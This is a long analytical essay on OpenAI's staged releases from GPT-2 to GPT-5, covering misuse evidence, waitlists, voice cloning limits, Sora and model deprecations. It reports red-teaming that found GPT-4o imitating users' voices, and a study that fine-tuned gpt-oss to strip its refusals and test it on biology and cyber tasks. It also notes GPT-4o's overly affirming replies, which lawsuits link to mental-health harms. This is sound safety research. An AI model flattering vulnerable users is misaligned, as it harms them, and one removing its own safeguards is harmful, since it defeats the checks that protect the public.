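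The Partnership surveyed 20 AI researchers after the dinner. Some wanted openness in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, it should use common rules instead of letting each organisation invent its own. The sample was small, and the organisers called it unscientific.

### What the absence of observed misuse shows

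In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 to help with spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing this and no actual cases.

The value of that finding depends on how well OpenAI could detect misuse. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers or used it through other people's websites, so OpenAI had no record of their prompts, and it couldn't reliably recognise the output. If it had a 10% chance of noticing any one campaign of misuse, it would have about a 5% chance (0.9^28) of missing all of 28 independent campaigns. If it had a 50% chance of noticing each one, it would have a similar chance (6%) of missing all of four. So the search is good evidence against widespread, careless abuse but poor evidence against a couple of dozen quiet operations. OpenAI may also have searched for the wrong things, since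 it later failed to foresee much of the misuse of GPT-3.

The delay probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse. It could have prevented much harm only if the full model was far more dangerous than the 774-million-parameter version, or if people had used the nine months to build good defences. The Cornell survey found little difference in credibility between the two models, and OpenAI didn't consider its own detector good enough to use alone. In November, OpenAI still had no cases of misuse to report, although the Brown model had been public since August.

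More probably, GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth abusing on a large scale. Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, came close to this view in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that the effects were less significant than OpenAI had expected. The most disruptive use so far had been low-quality text produced to make money online, which was not on OpenAI's list. Clark added that misuse spread mainly once the tools became very easy to use. Difficulty of use can't fully explain the lack of misuse in 2019, because Adam King launched Talk to Transformer, a website where people could try the newly released models, in May of that year, as OpenAI noted in August.

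OpenAI couldn't have known this in February 2019. Waiting a few months to find out how convincing the text was seems reasonable, since it could not undo a release. The last three months of the delay are harder to justify as a precaution, because a model half the size of the full one and a full-size imitation were already public.

### How the authors look back

Clark regrets how little evidence OpenAI offered. The company had tested generated news articles against real ones, but it warned about impersonation without running an experiment on it. Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 led more people to build copies to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's first announcement fits that suspicion. An immediate release might have led to fewer copies, but it would also have given everyone the original, so the number of copies is a poor measure of the harm.

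Clark's strongest argument against relying on control is the falling cost of training. Clark took a public estimate of $50,000 for 2019 and calculated that the same training cost about $250 in 2024, a 200-fold fall in five years. At that average rate, the cost falls by slightly more than half in nine months. During any staged release of downloadable models, therefore, building a substitute keeps getting cheaper.

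OpenAI and Brundage disagree about why the company was cautious. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had been preparing for a sudden arrival of AGI, but Brundage says none of the caution depended on that assumption. By his account, as Nolan reported it, OpenAI foreshadowed iterative deployment by releasing the model incrementally and sharing lessons at each step, and many security experts thanked the company.

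The 2019 announcement lists spam, impersonation and fake news as dangers and doesn't mention a sudden leap to AGI, which supports Brundage's account of the immediate motive. OpenAI's version also has some support, because the company described the decision as an early case of safety concerns that it expected to grow, and hoped other developers would learn from the experiment. Brundage's description fits the months from May onwards better than February, when OpenAI had published one small model and had not yet announced a second.

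## Image, voice and video generators, 2022–2024

After GPT-2, OpenAI kept its image, voice and video generators on its own servers. Their possible harms were easier to imagine than GPT-2's: a fake photograph of a politician, a phone call imitating a relative's voice, or a sexual image of someone who never posed for one.

### DALL·E 2 and its waiting list

DALL·E 2 makes images from written descriptions. In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for faults in it, and one of their main suggestions was to give only trusted users access at first. OpenAI took the advice, and according to an article in the AI Incident Database, about 400 people had access in the early weeks.

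Everyone else could join a waiting list. In May 2022, OpenAI announced that it would admit up to 1,000 people from the list each week (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). At that rate, admitting a million people would have taken about 19 years. Two months later, OpenAI promised to invite a million people "over the coming weeks" (OpenAI, 2022, *DALL·E now available in beta*).

| Date in 2022 | Change in access |
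|---|---|
| April | OpenAI starts a research preview for a few trusted users |
| 18 May | OpenAI begins admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the list |
| 21 June | OpenAI lets users share realistic faces |
| Mid-July | Midjourney, a rival image generator, opens its beta to everyone |
| 20 July | OpenAI starts inviting a million people and selling credits |
| 22 August | Stability AI lets anyone download Stable Diffusion |
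| About 19 September | OpenAI lets users upload and edit pictures of real faces |
| 28 September | OpenAI drops the waiting list |
| 3 November | OpenAI opens DALL·E to developers through its API |

OpenAI gradually loosened DALL-E 2's rules on faces. At first it asked users not to share any photorealistic image containing a face. It lifted that request in June, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) reported, but in July it was still rejecting uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict celebrities or politicians. It allowed uploads of real faces from September, and Gizmodo (2022) reported that month that users were already turning themselves into wrestlers and dungeon masters. The content policy also banned violent, adult and political images, and OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data.

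By mid-May the early users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's systems flagged fewer than 0.05% of those that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags as violations. Confirmed violations were therefore below 0.015% of downloaded or shared images. That rate is low, but OpenAI had chosen these users and asked them to avoid the riskiest kind of picture, and the figure excludes any violations the systems missed. At the same rate, the 2 million images that users were making each day by September could have included up to 300 confirmed violations, if people had downloaded or shared them all.

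Early users of the DALL·E 2 preview flagged biased pictures, and OpenAI used their reports to test a fix that made the people in its images more varied when a prompt such as "CEO" gave no race or gender. Artists' comments led to a tool for extending a picture beyond its edges. When OpenAI ended the waitlist, it credited real-world use with making its filters harder to get round (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). DALL·E 3's lists of blocked terms also came partly from DALL·E 2 and from early users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*. None of this establishes that the preview had to last nearly six months, since OpenAI published no measure of how good the filters had to be before it would open the service.

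### Did Stable Diffusion shorten the wait?

Stability AI also staged its release, but much faster. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reports more than 10,000 beta testers making 1.7 million images a day, and offers the weights to researchers who ask for access. On 22 August the company released the weights to the public. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, saw one crucial difference from DALL·E: "they released the whole thing."

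Stability AI distributed Stable Diffusion's safeguards in the same download as the model. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the licence makes users responsible for legal and ethical use, and a classifier that removes unwanted images is on by default but easy to adjust. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics card memory, which many gaming computers already had. Someone with the hardware and patience to run it no longer had to get past OpenAI's filters to make a fake picture of a politician.

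OpenAI relaxed its rule on sharing faces two months before Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion, and began inviting a million people one month before the release. These dates don't support the claim that Stable Diffusion forced OpenAI to open up. Midjourney's open beta came just before those invitations, according to VentureBeat's chronology, but OpenAI can hardly have planned prices, credits and a million invitations in a few days. It may have anticipated its rivals' releases and planned accordingly.

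Competition is a better explanation for OpenAI's decisions in September 2022. OpenAI began accepting real faces four weeks after Stable Diffusion came out and dropped the DALL·E waitlist nine days later. It said it had gone slowly for safety reasons, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2* (2022) reported, and that better safety systems now allowed it to stop. The timing fits that explanation too. By then DALL·E had more than 1.5 million active users, so OpenAI had already passed the million it had promised to invite, and removing the waitlist was a smaller step than it looked. Rivals probably shortened the wait by some weeks. A stronger claim would need evidence that OpenAI relaxed a safeguard before it was ready, and nothing it published shows that.

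Some users had lost interest in DALL-E by the time it dropped its waitlist. A commenter quoted in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) found it amazing "how DALL-E missed the boat" after starting without an equal. But many people still wanted it. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reports more than 3 million users by 3 November, twice the September figure.

DALL·E use was still rationed after the waitlist ended. After the first month, a user got 15 free credits a month, enough for 60 images, and had to pay $15 for about 460 more. DALL·E's active users averaged between one and two images a day, while Stability AI's testers were making about 170 each.

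OpenAI has since replaced DALL·E in ChatGPT with newer image models. OpenAI says that one of them, ChatGPT Images 2.0, has filters for written requests, uploaded pictures and finished images. Stability AI cannot add such filters to the copies of the 2022 version of Stable Diffusion that people have kept on their computers.

### Voice Engine: a feature held back for years

Voice Engine can read any text aloud in a person's voice, using a 15-second recording of that person. OpenAI built it in late 2022 and announced it on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, saying it would preview the technology "but not widely release" it.

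Millions of people had already been listening to Voice Engine for months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers since November. Both offered only voices that OpenAI had made with paid actors. OpenAI had therefore released the model but withheld its ability to copy a voice supplied by the user.

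A small group of partners could use that function. Doctors at a Rhode Island health system restored the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, using the soundtrack of a video made for a school project. HeyGen translated videos into other languages while keeping the speakers' own voices. OpenAI required the partners to get explicit consent from the original speaker and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. It also watermarked the audio to make it traceable, and barred partners from letting individual users create their own voices.

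OpenAI was worried about impersonation, particularly in an election year, and had been showing the technology to policymakers since the summer of 2023. It said any wide release should include a check that the original speaker had knowingly contributed the voice, and a "no-go voice list" to stop copies of prominent people. It also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. That request is the best argument for the delay, because banks need time to replace their security systems.

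Criminals could already use other companies' tools, however. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs had launched its beta about a year earlier and was worth $1.1 billion by January 2024, according to Entrepreneur. OpenAI's restraint kept one more cloning tool, possibly a very good one, out of wide circulation. It could not protect banks from voices cloned with other tools, so most of the public benefit depended on whether banks and others acted on the warning.

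In September 2026, almost two and a half years after the preview, OpenAI was still restricting voice cloning. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) tells developers interested in the Custom Voices feature to contact the sales team about eligibility. OpenAI's instructions require approved customers to submit a separate recording in which the speaker consents to the copy. This requirement meets the first of the company's 2024 conditions fairly directly. The limited preview has become permanent trusted access, and OpenAI has given no date for opening it to everyone.

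### Advanced Voice Mode: shown in May, delivered in September

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could laugh, sing and answer a spoken question in about a third of a second. The existing voice feature took 2.8 or 5.4 seconds on average, depending on the model, because it passed each question through three separate programs. The new model, GPT-4o, handled sound directly. OpenAI released the model's text and image abilities that day, and in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) it promised ChatGPT Plus subscribers an early test version of the new voice mode "in the coming weeks".

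The demonstration immediately caused confusion. Subscribers could select GPT-4o, press the headphones icon and talk, but the app was still using the old voice feature. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, noted that OpenAI added a warning to the iPhone app on 16 May, three days after the demonstration.

On 25 June OpenAI postponed the alpha by a month. In a notice printed by VentureBeat, it said it needed to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content, improve the user experience, and prepare the infrastructure to serve millions of people without slowing down. A small group got the alpha at the end of July. OpenAI gave the feature to all Plus and Team subscribers from 24 September, four months after the demonstration, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Voice Assistant to All Paid ChatGPT Users* (2024) reported. Subscribers in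 the European Union waited until 22 October.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes the testing in unusual detail. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested the model in four phases from early March to late June. In the first phase, 10 testers used an unfinished model, and in the last, 65 used the iPhone app as a customer would.

Testers found that in rare cases the model imitated the user's voice. In one recording it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's. OpenAI responded by training the model on preset voices and adding a classifier that checks the output as the model produces it and stops it if the voice changes. In internal tests the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision in English was 0.96, so about one alarm in 25 was false.

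Other scores improved between an early version and the released one:

| Behaviour tested | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a person by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Agrees to identify the speaker of a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
| Responds correctly when asked to infer personal traits from a voice | 60% | 84% |

The first row shows that failures fell from 17 in 100 to 2 in 100, and the second shows that the model also became less likely to refuse a harmless request. These gains are real, but they can't all be attributed to the delay. The early version predates the demonstration, so some of the improvement may have come before OpenAI made any promises.

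Subscribers were angry about the postponement. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-4o Advanced Voice features* (2024) reported that one called it the "biggest rug pull in history" and that others said on Reddit that they had cancelled. TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode* noted that the new autumn date could also slip, because it depended on meeting OpenAI's "high safety and reliability bar". In the forum thread *Waiting for advanced voice mode*, one subscriber threatened to cancel unless access came within 72 hours, and another dismissed the safety explanation.

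The complaint about payment has some merit. Somebody who subscribed on 13 May to get the new voice mode would have made five monthly payments, totalling $100, by 24 September. OpenAI had promised the alpha "within ChatGPT Plus", which many readers understandably took to mean all Plus subscribers. The released version also did less than the one demonstrated in May. The model sang in the demonstration, but OpenAI told the alpha version not to sing, as part of its protection against copying music. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024) found many of the demonstrated features still missing in late September.

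Some subscribers defended the wait. One in the same thread worried that a depressed person might get worse by talking to a voice that praised everything they did. OpenAI's 2024 system card focuses on other issues, such as impersonation and privacy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) lists emotional reliance, psychosis and mania among the areas tested, and describes this testing as drawing on lessons from Advanced Voice Mode.

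GPT-Live replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the standard voice of ChatGPT in July 2026. OpenAI began rolling it out to free and paying users worldwide on the day of the announcement. The new model speaks only in preset voices. It couldn't handle video or screen sharing at launch, so OpenAI kept the older voice modes available for those functions.

### Sora and the artists who opened the door

OpenAI first showed Sora on 15 February 2024, in sample videos of up to a minute generated from written prompts. It gave access to red-teamers and to some artists, designers and film-makers. In March Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that Sora would be available to the public that year, possibly within months, and that OpenAI would not release anything unless it was confident about its possible effect on elections. In October Kevin Weil, the chief product officer,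 blamed the delay on the model's quality, on impersonation and other safety problems, and on a shortage of computing power.

On 26 November some of the artists set up a page on Hugging Face where anyone could make videos with their access to Sora. About three hours later, OpenAI suspended access for all the early testers. Sora ran on OpenAI's servers, so the protesters could share their access, which OpenAI could revoke, but not the model itself.

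In their open letter, the artists objected mainly to the terms of the programme, not to the speed of release. They complained that hundreds of artists were testing the product and giving feedback without pay for a company valued at $150 billion, while only a few would win a competition to have their films screened. Artists also needed OpenAI's approval before sharing any video. They concluded that the programme existed to make Sora look good to other artists, which they called "art washing", but wrote that they had nothing against AI as an artistic tool. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or use Sora.

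An earlier public launch would have ended the approval rule but left the artists unpaid for months of testing. The approval rule matters more for judging staged releases. OpenAI had a plausible safety reason for it, which was to keep people from using unreleased software to spread realistic fake videos. But if testers need the company's approval to publish anything, outsiders see the best results and can't tell how often the model fails, so they learn very little from a preview that is informative for the company.

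OpenAI opened Sora to Plus and Pro subscribers on 9 December, thirteen days after the protest and almost ten months after the first videos. By then several rivals, including Runway and Luma, had public video generators. So many people tried to sign up that OpenAI had to close registration temporarily. At launch, OpenAI blocked sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and sexual material involving children, let only a few users upload pictures of people, and put visible watermarks on videos by default.

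The worst trouble came with a later product. In September 2025 OpenAI launched a separate Sora app that let people insert themselves into short videos (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Advocacy groups and academics objected to the spread of nonconsensual images and realistic deepfakes, and OpenAI had to restrict videos of public figures (OPB, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app*, 2026). OpenAI had spent its ten months of caution in 2024 on a tool for making clips, and the app then changed what people could do with that tool and how quickly the results spread.

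In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios reported that the product was using a lot of scarce computing power, and OpenAI cited focus and growing demand for computing, not deepfakes, in its statement. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also dropping its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT and winding down a $1 billion deal with Disney. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on 24 September (*What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). The research team moved on to simulating the physical world for robots.

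### The risks named and the safeguards in place

OpenAI named much the same dangers for all of these products, but it protected against some far more firmly than others.

| Risk | OpenAI's protection | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation in pictures | DALL·E 2 rejected public figures and, until September 2022, uploads of real faces | Anyone could make such pictures with Stable Diffusion |
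| Fraud with a copied voice | OpenAI kept cloning from the public, and Advanced Voice Mode had only preset voices | Criminals could use another company's cloning tool |
| Deception in elections | DALL·E 2 banned political content, and Sora reached subscribers after the US election of November 2024 | Rival image, voice and video tools were available before the vote |
| Sexual images of real people | DALL·E 2 filtered adult content, and Sora blocked sexual deepfakes | Users could switch off Stable Diffusion's filter, and nonconsensual images spread during the later Sora app's run |

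The protections that were hardest to get around removed a function entirely. A user who can choose only from a few preset voices can't get a neighbour's voice, however they word the request. A filter, by contrast, has to classify every request correctly, and determined users can keep trying. But removing a function also denies it to people with good uses for it, such as the patient with the brain tumour, unless the developer gives them separate access.

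Advanced Voice Mode reached all American Plus subscribers six weeks before the 2024 election, but OpenAI kept voice cloning closed to the public. It could do this because it had separated cloning, which worried it, from the voice conversations people were waiting for. It could not divide its video generator, Sora, as neatly, because a realistic video of an invented event can mislead voters even if it shows no real person.

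### How an early demonstration starts the clock

Users start waiting for a product when they see it demonstrated, so a developer can work on it for years beforehand without annoying anyone. OpenAI had Voice Engine for about 16 months before announcing it, and no customer complained about that period because none knew of the product.

Subscribers waited 19 weeks between the demonstration of Advanced Voice Mode and its wide release. If OpenAI had first shown the feature when the alpha began at the end of July, they would have waited eight weeks for the same release. OpenAI could therefore have avoided the other eleven weeks of waiting by showing the feature later, without faster engineering.

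Developers have legitimate reasons to show a technology early. OpenAI argued that people should understand where synthetic voices were heading whether or not it ever released Voice Engine widely, and a bank that hears about voice cloning in March can start changing its procedures then. Early demonstrations also attract subscribers and give existing customers a reason not to leave for a rival. One poster in the voice-mode thread recommended Google's Gemini Live as better than ChatGPT's current voice feature, but not as good as ChatGPT's upcoming one.

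A company can warn the public about a new capability without promising to sell it. OpenAI announced Voice Engine without a release date or a link to a subscription, and said it might never release it widely. With Advanced Voice Mode, it gave a rough date and named the paid plan, so people could buy the plan and feel cheated while they waited. A company that wants to show an unfinished product can tell customers that their subscription doesn't include it yet, and wait to announce a date until a small group has used it successfully.

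## August 2025: an open-weight model delayed, GPT-5 given to everyone at once

The subscribers who waited for Advanced Voice Mode had wanted OpenAI to move faster. In August 2025, however, its quick release of GPT-5 caused far more anger than its slow release of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August after postponing it twice. Two days later it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the models people had been using.

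### Two postponements

OpenAI had planned to release its open-weight model in June. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*, Altman then postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing". His explanation didn't mention safety.

OpenAI gave safety as its reason for the second delay. On 11 July, days before the new launch date, Altman wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and didn't know how long these would take. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that extra care was needed because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, made the same point when he said "This one can't be deprecated", as The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported. To deprecate a model is to announce its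 retirement, which OpenAI does routinely with models on its own servers. OpenAI had not published an open-weight language model since GPT-2.

Developers wanted a model they could run and modify on their own machines. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* supported the delay while acknowledging that it would disappoint some developers. In a poll on the same page, 75% of respondents wanted AI companies to delay launches for safety and 10% thought delays hurt progress. The respondents were readers of a phone website, so the poll is weak evidence of what developers thought.

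The second delay lasted about three weeks, a short wait for a release that OpenAI could not undo. Developers also had alternatives, because two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing.

### Testing the model as an attacker would use it

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tested what an attacker could get out of the model by retraining it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of open-weight models usually test whether the released version refuses dangerous requests. The researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such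 a model from scratch.

OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether a retrained gpt-oss would reach the High level in the company's Preparedness Framework, and whether it would be much more dangerous than models people could already download. For the first question, they compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For the second, they compared it with the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking and DeepSeek R1-0528.

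Retraining helped considerably in biology, but the retrained model beat o3 on only one of the researchers' own tests, by a single point, and remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally better than the other open-weight models, mostly by small margins. But on a new test built from unpublished laboratory procedures, both the retrained model and the ordinary one scored clearly higher than those other models.

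In cybersecurity, retraining raised scores on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early on promising approaches.

Repeated attempts could partly make up for this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional exercises if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but hundreds of failures on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention. The researchers compared the cybersecurity scores only with o3's, so the study doesn't show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than other open-weight models.

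OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High. METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang had reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. It declined to rerun every test with a stronger supporting set-up because it expected little improvement. But Wallace and colleagues write that they may have underestimated the model, partly because their tools and set-ups were simple. They also had little training data, and most of their tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

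The researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so their comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

The release of rival models made gpt-oss easier to justify but did not make it safer. SecureBio had compared the retrained version with DeepSeek R1-0528, the best open-weight model available to it at the time, and found that the retrained model scored a few points higher on average. When Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, OpenAI ran its own comparisons and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss.

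This way of reasoning can go wrong over a series of releases. Suppose a model that scores 70 on some test is dangerous, and the best open-weight model scores 40. If each release scores three points higher than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small extra risk, but the tenth release reaches 70. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and advise developers to also consider the absolute level of risk.

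The study also found that further training brought the model's refusals close to zero, so its own safeguards would do little against a determined attacker. Before the original training, OpenAI had removed hazardous material and roughly halved several sets of biology data, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without the same reduction. The case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depended on the limits of its capabilities.

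It is hard to tell how much of this work needed the extra three weeks. The study gave OpenAI good grounds for releasing the model, but the company has not described any dangerous fault that the delay gave it time to fix. OpenAI had also worked with a few early partners, including the telecommunications company Orange. At launch it announced a red-teaming contest with a $500,000 prize fund (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). A contest after release can improve later models and help people build protections around this one, but it can't fix copies already downloaded.

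### GPT-5 replaces eight models

The permanence of an open-weight release worried OpenAI, but it also protects users. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can keep using it as long as they have a computer that can run it. By contrast, ChatGPT's about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 could use only the models OpenAI chose to offer there.

On 7 August OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced eight of those models, including GPT-4o, the default for most users, and the reasoning model o3. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no deprecation period. When someone reopened an old conversation, ChatGPT continued it with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

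OpenAI switched accounts to GPT-5 gradually. Its release notes described the model as "slowly rolling out", and on 8 August Altman wrote that reaching everyone was taking longer than planned. But users couldn't go back once OpenAI had switched their accounts, so the gradual rollout didn't help those who disliked the new model.

The change was sensible because users had previously chosen from a list of models with names such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which Altman called a "very confusing mess", according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Many people never changed the default, so they missed a year of improvements. GPT-5 automatically sent simple prompts to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons before answering.

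The switcher broke on the first day, and some hard questions went to the fast model. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that the switcher was out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* described users mocking GPT-5's simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. Users could not tell whether the model or the switcher was at fault, and ChatGPT no longer offered the old models for comparison.

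A smaller first stage would probably have exposed this fault while affecting fewer people. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users is seven million people, more than enough to notice that hard questions were getting poor answers. But a smaller stage might have missed faults that appear only under heavy load. API use roughly doubled in the first 24 hours, and VentureBeat reported that this contributed to instability.

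A slow rollout can reduce the damage from a broken switcher, but it can't make a new model seem like a bigger improvement. William Falcon, head of the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset mainly because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. Axios added that OpenAI's leaders had raised expectations for a model that was already late.

Information Age reported 5,000 hours of safety testing on GPT-5, some of it with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI treated the reasoning version as High in biology under its Preparedness Framework and added safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. But the framework deals with catastrophes, so a model can pass every test in it and still disrupt the lives of millions of people who relied on its predecessor.

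### Lost workflows and a lost friend

Some users had built their work around GPT-4o. One Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on it for creative collaboration and roleplay, and GPT-5 felt different enough to affect their ability to work. A model that scores higher on coding tests can be worse for a novelist who has spent months learning to get a certain style out of the old one.

Others had become attached to GPT-4o itself. One user quoted in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning". A moderator of a forum for people in relationships with AI models told Information Age that many members were "freaking out".

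On 8 August, a day after the launch, Altman agreed to bring GPT-4o back as an option for Plus subscribers. On 12 August OpenAI restored it to the standard menu for all paying users and let them switch on several other old models. Free users did not get GPT-4o back. OpenAI also let people choose between automatic, fast and reasoning modes for GPT-5. VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again.

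At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, Altman said, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout." According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, the company had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome a better model. Roytburg reported that Altman told the reporters OpenAI had learned a lesson about changing a product for so many users in one day.

Altman also estimated that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT. Even a tenth of 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 700,000 people. He described a much larger group who had no such relationship but were used to ChatGPT responding in a certain, supportive way. The change was less painful for them, but they had no warning of it either.

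Bringing GPT-4o back carried risks. Shortly before launching GPT-5, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. By February 2026 the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026).

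Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison reported, saw an ethical difficulty in that ChatGPT should be more careful with people who rely on it for advice about their lives, but those people may suffer if the support they are used to disappears without warning. OpenAI could reduce that shock by withdrawing the model gradually, but vulnerable people would then be using it for longer. The best compromise is probably to announce a fixed end date well ahead and improve the old model's safeguards in the meantime.

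### Why developers were happier

Altman responded to the complaints by saying that OpenAI's API traffic had doubled in 48 hours, ChatGPT was reaching record numbers of daily users, and many people loved the model switcher, as quoted by Futurism. Platformer, whose reporter attended the dinner, wrote that API revenue had doubled. Within a week, the software companies Cursor, Vercel and Factory made GPT-5 the default in some of their products, according to Geek News Central's *Sam Altman Says Open AI “Totally Screwed Up Some Things”* (2025).

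These figures are good evidence that developers wanted GPT-5 quickly. Some of the early traffic must have come from people trying it out, but companies don't usually change a product's default model out of curiosity. If OpenAI had held GPT-5 back for a month to smooth the transition in ChatGPT, those developers would have gone a month without a model they found useful.

OpenAI left the older models in the API, so developers never had to go through the abrupt change made in ChatGPT. A programmer could compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same task, switch when the new model worked better, and switch back the same afternoon if it caused trouble. Because the customers who responded best to the launch were those who could keep the old model, the figures don't show that the abrupt change in ChatGPT was harmless.

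### Gradual change without a longer wait

OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o on the same day, 7 August, although a company can time these decisions separately. It could have offered GPT-5 as an option that day, made it the default a few weeks later, and removed GPT-4o after a further period of notice. This would have given people who depended on GPT-4o time to adapt without delaying GPT-5 for those who wanted it.

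An optional launch would also have made the switcher's failure less disruptive, since anyone who got a foolish answer could have returned to GPT-4o for the day. It would have given OpenAI better information about what to improve, for example if people went back to GPT-4o for writing but not for arithmetic. A company that removes the old model first has to work this out from angry posts.

However, letting people choose when to switch does little to prevent misuse, because someone who wants a new model to plan an attack will switch on the first day. A developer releasing a model with dangerous capabilities still needs safeguards at launch or a preview limited to people it has vetted. An optional switch from GPT-4o would have addressed a different problem from GPT-5's biology safeguards, and OpenAI could have offered it alongside them.

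The main drawback of an overlap is that it ties up computing power. Offering two models doesn't double the work, since each message goes to only one, but the company has to reserve chips for the old model even when few people use it. OpenAI was short of chips in August 2025. Altman said it had better models than GPT-5 that it couldn't offer for lack of capacity, and when the company restored old models, it limited GPT-4.5 to the $200-a-month Pro plan because of its cost. Each old model also lengthens the list of models, which OpenAI was trying to simplify. These are good reasons to end an overlap after some months, but not to skip it entirely.

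### How OpenAI has retired models since

OpenAI released the next upgrade, GPT-5.1, more gradually. The rollout began on 12 November 2025 with paying users, followed by free ones, and was spread over several days to keep the service stable. Business and university customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans had a seven-day period in which they could switch the model on before it became their default. Paying subscribers could keep using GPT-5 for three months, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) presented the model's warmer tone as a response to users who wanted ChatGPT to be enjoyable to talk to.

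The notice that ChatGPT users get has nevertheless varied a good deal:

| Model leaving ChatGPT | Announcement | Last day or removal | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and seven others | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 3 months |
| GPT-4o, for the second time | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
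| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

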